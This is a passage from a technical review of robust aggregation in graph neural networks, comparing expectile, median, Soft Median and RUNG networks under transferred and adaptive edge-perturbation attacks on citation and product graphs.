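Zhu and Lan (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation*, later tested these aggregators on a wider range of graphs, comparing nine networks on thirteen clean datasets, most of them heterophilic. The median again matched or beat the GCN on many of them, but the Soft Medoid had the worst average rank. It was close to the GCN on Cora (84.4% against 85.8%) but far behind on Roman-empire, a strongly heterophilic graph with 18 classes (41.1% against 68.2%). This may be because unusual neighbours on such a graph are often informative, and the Soft Medoid gives them little weight.

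Zhu and Lan propose a different replacement for the mean, the expectile. In each coordinate it is the value u that minimises

Σ_j w_j · |τ − 1{x_j ≤ u}| · (x_j − u)²,

where w_j is the usual weight of input j in a mean and the indicator 1{x_j ≤ u} is 1 if x_j is at most u and 0 otherwise. Inputs above the output thus get the extra weight τ, and those below it get 1 − τ. The network learns τ separately for each layer. At τ = 1/2 the expectile is the mean, and as τ approaches 0 or 1 it behaves like a minimum or a maximum.

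Because the formula squares each deviation, a distant input still has more influence than a near one, and a single outlier can move the expectile any distance. Its breakdown point is therefore as low as the mean's, but it can resist outliers on one side. With τ = 0.8 in the six-node example, v has the value 0.62 after the attack and keeps its class. The attacker would need a feature below −12 to flip it, compared with −3 for the mean. The node at the other end of the edge, u, becomes easier to flip, since a feature above 3 is enough, compared with 12 for the mean.

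Zhu and Lan also tested six of the networks with noisy features, deleted same-class edges and added cross-class edges. The expectile network had the best average rank, 1.88, ahead of the median network at 3.83 and the GCN at 4.76. Because they chose the edge changes at random, the ranking shows tolerance of noise but cannot establish that the expectile withstands an attack.

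## Attacks designed for robust aggregators, and the bias that remains

Most of the attacks in the previous section were transfer attacks, which select edges that distort a GCN's weighted mean. An attacker who knows that the network uses a median or a Soft Medoid would choose different edges.

The same problem had already appeared in research on image classifiers. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* cites one project that evaded ten methods for detecting attacks, and another that broke seven of nine defences because they worked mainly by making gradients useless to the attacker. Almost none of the defences for graph neural networks had been tested comparably.

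Many of those defences were also based on the edges that one attack, often Nettack, had inserted. Their designers found a property that distinguished these edges from genuine ones and built a filter for it. One such filter deletes edges between papers with few words in common. An attacker who knows the rule can search among the edges that pass. A typical Cora node has almost 2,500 possible new neighbours, so a filter that rejected nine in ten would still leave about 250.

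### Seven defences under adaptive attack

The researchers sorted 49 published defences by how they work and picked seven, usually the most cited of their kind, before running any experiments. The seven included the Soft Median with graph diffusion; the word-overlap filter; GNNGuard, which reweights edges in every layer by the similarity of their endpoints; and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the data.

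The attacker in these tests knows the data, the trained weights and every detail of the defence. The researchers usually began with edges transferred from related models or with a brute-force search, then followed the gradients of the defended network. If part of a defence gave no useful gradient, they removed it or replaced it with a smoother function during the search, then tested the resulting edges on the intact defence. For the Soft Median network, they switched off the step that discards weak links so that every possible edge had a gradient.

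SVD-GCN shows how much this can matter. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the graph's main patterns and filters out most of the edges that Nettack inserts. The researchers approximated the filter's effect on a change δA by

LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ Weight(A),

where LRA is the low-rank approximation, ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and Weight(A) measures how well each possible edge fits the main patterns of the clean graph. Edges that fit well pass through the filter. With 2% of the edges in Cora ML changed, the strongest attack reduced accuracy to below 24%. The first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days to develop, and the one on the word-overlap filter took half an hour.

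The main experiments used Cora ML and Citeseer, with attacks before and after training, on single nodes and on the whole test set. The researchers tuned each defence and the undefended GCN for robustness, to avoid dismissing a defence because of poor settings. They summarised robustness by the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges.

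By this measure, the defences were on average 40% less robust under adaptive attacks than under transferred ones. Almost half did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the rest were about equal to it. GRAND and the Soft Median network kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported. Unusually, the Soft Median's designers had attacked it directly, but the new attacks lowered its accuracy further.

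The attackers also shifted towards deleting edges, which was disproportionately useful against the Soft Median, GNNGuard and GRAND. This makes sense for an aggregator that gives outliers little weight, because it weakens the effect of inserted edges but cannot restore a genuine neighbour that the attacker has removed.

### Squared, absolute and flattening penalties

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* offers an explanation for why the Soft Median does better than a GCN and still fails at larger budgets. It treats message passing as smoothing, in which the network looks for embeddings f that differ little across edges. Leaving out the degree weights, the embeddings minimise

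Σ_(i,j) ρ(‖f_i − f_j‖) + λ Σ_i ‖f_i − f_i⁽⁰⁾‖²,

where the first sum runs over the edges. The function ρ is the penalty for a difference across an edge, f_i⁽⁰⁾ is the vector that the network computes from node i's own features, and λ controls how closely the node keeps to that vector.

If the two ends of an edge differ by y, the slope ρ′(y) is how strongly the edge pulls them together. The neighbour's vector then has weight ρ′(y)/y in the resulting average.

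| Penalty | ρ(y) | Pull | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | y² | 2y | 2 |
| Absolute | y | 1 | 1/y |
| Flattening, y < γ | y − y²/(2γ) | 1 − y/γ | 1/y − 1/γ |
| Flattening, y ≥ γ | γ/2 | 0 | 0 |

GCN smoothing corresponds to the squared penalty. Every edge has the same weight before degree normalisation, so an outlier's pull grows with its distance. The coordinate-wise median minimises the sum of absolute differences from its inputs, so each input pulls equally hard at any distance. The flattening penalty, which statisticians call the minimax concave penalty, resembles the absolute penalty for small differences but is constant beyond the threshold γ, so a very dissimilar neighbour has no pull.

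The proposed network, RUNG, uses the flattening penalty. It first computes f⁽⁰⁾ from each node's own features, then applies ten smoothing layers of the form

f_i ← ( Σ_j W_ij f_j / √(d_i d_j) + λ f_i⁽⁰⁾ ) / ( Σ_j W_ij / d_i + λ ),

where j runs over the neighbours of i, and W_ij = max(0, 1/y_ij − 1/γ). Each layer recalculates y_ij from the current embeddings, after dividing each by the square root of its node's degree. If every W_ij were 1, the formula would be that of APPNP, the network that mixes a node's original prediction back in at every step.

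The paper groups the Soft Median with TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, two other networks that also penalise absolute differences but compute the result with different algorithms. The three had similar accuracy under adaptive attack, which supports the grouping. The Soft Median fits the group less exactly because its weights fall exponentially with distance from the median, so a very distant input has almost no direct pull, although bad inputs still move the median itself.

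### How a bounded bias adds up

With the absolute penalty, k inserted neighbours on the same side pull the output with a total strength of k. The output moves until the genuine neighbours balance that pull. Each insertion adds only a small shift, but the total shift grows as more neighbours are inserted.

Suppose a node has genuine inputs 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4, and the attacker inserts k inputs of −4. The table gives the value that minimises each total penalty, with γ = 2 and without the f⁽⁰⁾ term.

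| Inserted inputs | Squared (mean) | Absolute (median) | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.43 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.88 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | −1.22 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 5 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 1 |

The median falls by 0.1 with each insertion until the fifth, when it breaks down. With the flattening penalty, the inserted inputs have no effect because they all lie more than 2 away.

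The last column assumes that the search for a minimum starts near the genuine inputs. The flattening penalty can have several minima, and with four insertions the one at −4 is already slightly lower than the one near the genuine inputs (a total penalty of 5 against 5.1). A tight cluster of bad inputs can therefore produce the lowest minimum before it forms a majority. RUNG has some protection because it starts from f⁽⁰⁾, which inserted edges cannot change after training.

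The researchers found the same pattern in a simulation with genuine points scattered around the origin and outliers around the point (8, 8). As the share of outliers grew, the estimate with the absolute penalty moved towards them, while the one with the flattening penalty stayed near the centre of the genuine points. They also measured how far attacks moved the aggregated vectors in trained networks. The total squared shift grew with the attack budget under the absolute penalty and stayed close to zero in RUNG.

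### Adaptive attacks on Cora ML

The main test attacks single nodes after training. The attack assigns a probability to each possible edge change, adjusts the probabilities by following the gradients of the defended network, and samples a set of changes within the budget. Budgets are a percentage of the target's degree, so at 100% the attacker can make five changes at a node with five neighbours. The table shows the percentage of targets that each network classified correctly.

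| Network | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| APPNP (squared) | 84.7 | 50.0 | 27.3 | 14.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| RUNG with absolute penalty | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 22.0 | 14.0 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
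| No edges | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

APPNP and the two versions of RUNG offer the most informative comparison because all three smooth a prediction made from each node's own features and differ mainly in the penalty. At a budget of 100%, accuracy was 14.0% with the squared penalty, 53.3% with the absolute penalty and 70.7% with the flattening penalty. In TWIRLS, adding a threshold to the absolute penalty also raised accuracy, from 12.0% to 40.7% at the largest budget.

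The Soft Median's results fit both its breakdown point and the gradual bias. Insertions can outnumber a node's genuine inputs only at budgets above 100%. Between 100% and 150%, accuracy collapsed from 46.7% to 8.0%. But it had already fallen by 33 points before that, while most of the inputs were still genuine. (Diffusion gives each node extra inputs, so the count is only approximate.)

RUNG shows no such collapse, even when the attacker may insert twice as many neighbours as the target had. This is consistent with the ceiling of one half on the breakdown point, because the proof of that ceiling assumes the attacker can add a shifted copy of f⁽⁰⁾, and here the attacker cannot. But the version of RUNG with the absolute penalty has the same f⁽⁰⁾ term and still fell to 14.0%, so that term alone is not enough to prevent the collapse.

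RUNG's accuracy varied between random splits of the data with a standard deviation of 5 to 11 points, so a gap of two or three points means little. The attack is also imperfect, since the Soft Median scored slightly higher at a budget of 200% than at 150%, even though an attacker with the larger budget could have used the smaller attack.

A better attack might lower RUNG's accuracy further, but RUNG's threshold could make such an attack hard to find. An edge beyond the threshold has zero weight and therefore no gradient, so a gradient-based attacker may overlook an edge that would gain weight after other insertions moved the target. For similar reasons, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* recommends switching off thresholds while searching for edges.

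### The network that ignores the graph

The last row of the table is for a multilayer perceptron, a neural network that classifies each node from its own features alone. Changing edges cannot affect it, so its accuracy stays at 72.6%. A graph neural network whose accuracy falls below 72.6% under attack would have done better without the edges.

The GCN was far less accurate than the perceptron even at the smallest attack budget. The Soft Median matched the perceptron at a budget of 20%, and RUNG matched it at 50%. From 100% onwards, RUNG was two to three points below the perceptron, which is within the margin of error. Without an attack, RUNG was 11 points more accurate. Its main achievement is therefore to benefit from reliable edges without losing much accuracy when edges are unreliable. It did not extract useful information from heavily attacked neighbourhoods.

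RUNG may level off near the perceptron because the smoothing formula returns f_i⁽⁰⁾, the prediction from the node's own features, when every edge at a node has zero weight.

RUNG's advantage was smaller when attacks targeted the whole test set. The edge-free network classified 65.0% of all test nodes correctly. After an adaptive attack changed 10% of the edges, accuracy was 69.6% for the GCN, 75.5% for the Soft Median and 75.7% for RUNG. With 40% of the edges changed, the Soft Median fell to 58.1% and RUNG to 65.1%. The researchers acknowledge that RUNG's gains over other robust networks come mainly at large budgets.

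### Edges between similar nodes

The researchers also compared the edges that adaptive attacks added against different penalties. Against RUNG, the attacker concentrated on edges between nodes with similar embeddings, because a neighbour farther away than γ has no weight, as the table of penalties shows. A neighbour with almost the same vector as the target has a large weight but barely moves the target. The attacker must therefore find nodes that are similar enough to keep some weight and different enough to move the target towards another class.

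Such edges do less damage individually, which is consistent with RUNG's results, but they are harder to recognise. A filter based on dissimilarity cannot remove them without also removing genuine edges, and lowering γ to prune more edges can slightly reduce accuracy on the clean graph.

### The 2026 benchmark

The large benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026 includes RUNG, ElasticGNN and GNNGuard, but neither a median network nor the Soft Median. ElasticGNN is the closest substitute, because it penalises absolute differences. The table shows the percentage of initially correct targets that each network misclassified after a change to one edge, averaged over seven attacks.

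| Network | Cora, evasion | Citeseer, evasion | Cora, poisoning | Citeseer, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 26.7 | 25.4 | 29.4 | 29.9 |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5 | 21.3 | 25.7 | 27.3 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 19.0 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

The first three networks rank in the order their penalties predict. The gap between RUNG and ElasticGNN widened with the budget, and after five changes their average rates were 33.2% and 43.9%. RUNG's average leaves out Pubmed, where it exceeded the time limit. Ngo and colleagues rank GRAND second to GNNGuard in one part of the paper and RUNG second in another, but after five changes GRAND's average was 40.9%, much worse than RUNG's.

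GNNGuard's first place conflicts with the adaptive tests on Cora ML, where it classified only 14.0% of targets correctly at a budget of 100%, compared with 70.7% for RUNG. The most likely reason is the type of attack. Ngo and colleagues mostly transfer edges from a GCN or a simplified version of one, to model attackers who do not know which defence they face. Such attacks tend to insert edges between dissimilar nodes, which GNNGuard removes. Together, the results suggest that GNNGuard is a good defence against attackers who do not know it is in use, but that informed attackers can get around it.

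Ngo and colleagues included a crude attack that deletes some of the target's edges and adds others to well-connected nodes from a random sample, without using any model. It ranked second of the seven attacks against RUNG, after Nettack. If a nearly random attack can outperform several that follow a GCN's gradients, those gradients are a poor way to find RUNG's weak points.

The benchmark did include one adaptive attack, on ElasticGNN and one other defence. It was at best slightly more effective than the transferred attack, and sometimes less effective. With three changes per target on Cora, made after training, ElasticGNN misclassified 37.9% of targets under the adaptive attack and 41.6% under the transferred one. This is weak evidence that adaptive attacks add little, because an attacker could reuse the transferred edges, so a well-designed adaptive attack should be at least as effective.

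RUNG is also slow. In the benchmark, it took about 131 seconds to train on Cora, compared with 5 for ElasticGNN and 2 for GNNGuard, and more than an hour on Pubmed. The RUNG paper, however, describes the computation required as comparable to a GCN's, up to a constant factor.

### Graphs with text

Newer datasets replace lists of words with text that a language model converts into vectors. *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a median network on four such graphs, with between about 41,000 and 87,000 nodes. The nodes are books or electronic products, and the edges link items that customers often buy or view together. The attack, SGA, changed edges after training.

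The GCN's accuracy collapsed, while the median network's was steadier. Both did much worse than RTA, the method Li and colleagues propose. For each item, RTA selects five related nodes by text similarity and proximity in the graph, then takes an ordinary mean of their vectors. It protects the mean by controlling which vectors enter it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of this selection, because RTA also uses training labels as inputs and prompts its language model to disregard misleading neighbours.

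The graph-free baseline is useful here too. The table compares RTA with a perceptron that uses no edges.

| Graph | RTA, clean | RTA, attacked | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 61.9% | 56.7% | 51.2% |
| History books | 87.0% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| Photo products | 88.7% | 80.3% | 60.7% |
| Computer products | 91.2% | 84.5% | 65.3% |

On the history books, the text alone gave better results than RTA under attack. On the two product graphs, other items were informative enough to be worth using even under this attack. SGA normally computes its edges on a simplified GCN, so the results are probably better evidence about transferred edges than about edges designed to defeat RTA or the median. Li and colleagues did not test RUNG, and neither 2026 study compares it directly with a median.

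### Pruning on heterophilous graphs

A defence that prunes dissimilar neighbours discards real information on a heterophilous graph. In an extreme case, Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard pruned every edge of Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages, so all seven attacks had a success rate of zero.

RUNG also had very low attack success rates on such graphs. After one edge change, attacks on the trained model succeeded on an average of 1.3% of targets on Chameleon and 1.7% on Squirrel, a similar graph, compared with 37% and 39% for the GCN. The main text of the benchmark calls RUNG the best defence on these graphs. Its appendix mistakenly describes the drop from 18.6% on homophilous graphs as a deterioration, although a lower attack success rate means a better defence.

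A low attack success rate still does not show that RUNG uses these graphs well. Ngo and colleagues attack only nodes that the network classified correctly beforehand, so the rate excludes nodes it had already misclassified. Pruning may explain part of RUNG's result, as it does for GNNGuard. RUNG probably kept some edges, because poisoning attacks succeeded on 12% to 14% of its targets but never succeeded against GNNGuard on Chameleon.

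Some graphs cause difficulty whatever the threshold γ. Suppose every edge joins a node of one class, with the value 1, to a node of the opposite class, with the value −1. A GCN could learn to reverse the sign of what it receives and classify every node from its neighbours. RUNG's smoothing layers have no learned weights that could do this. If γ is below 2, they cut every edge, and if it is higher, they pull the two classes together. RUNG was tested mainly on homophilous graphs, and its paper leaves heterophilous ones to future work.
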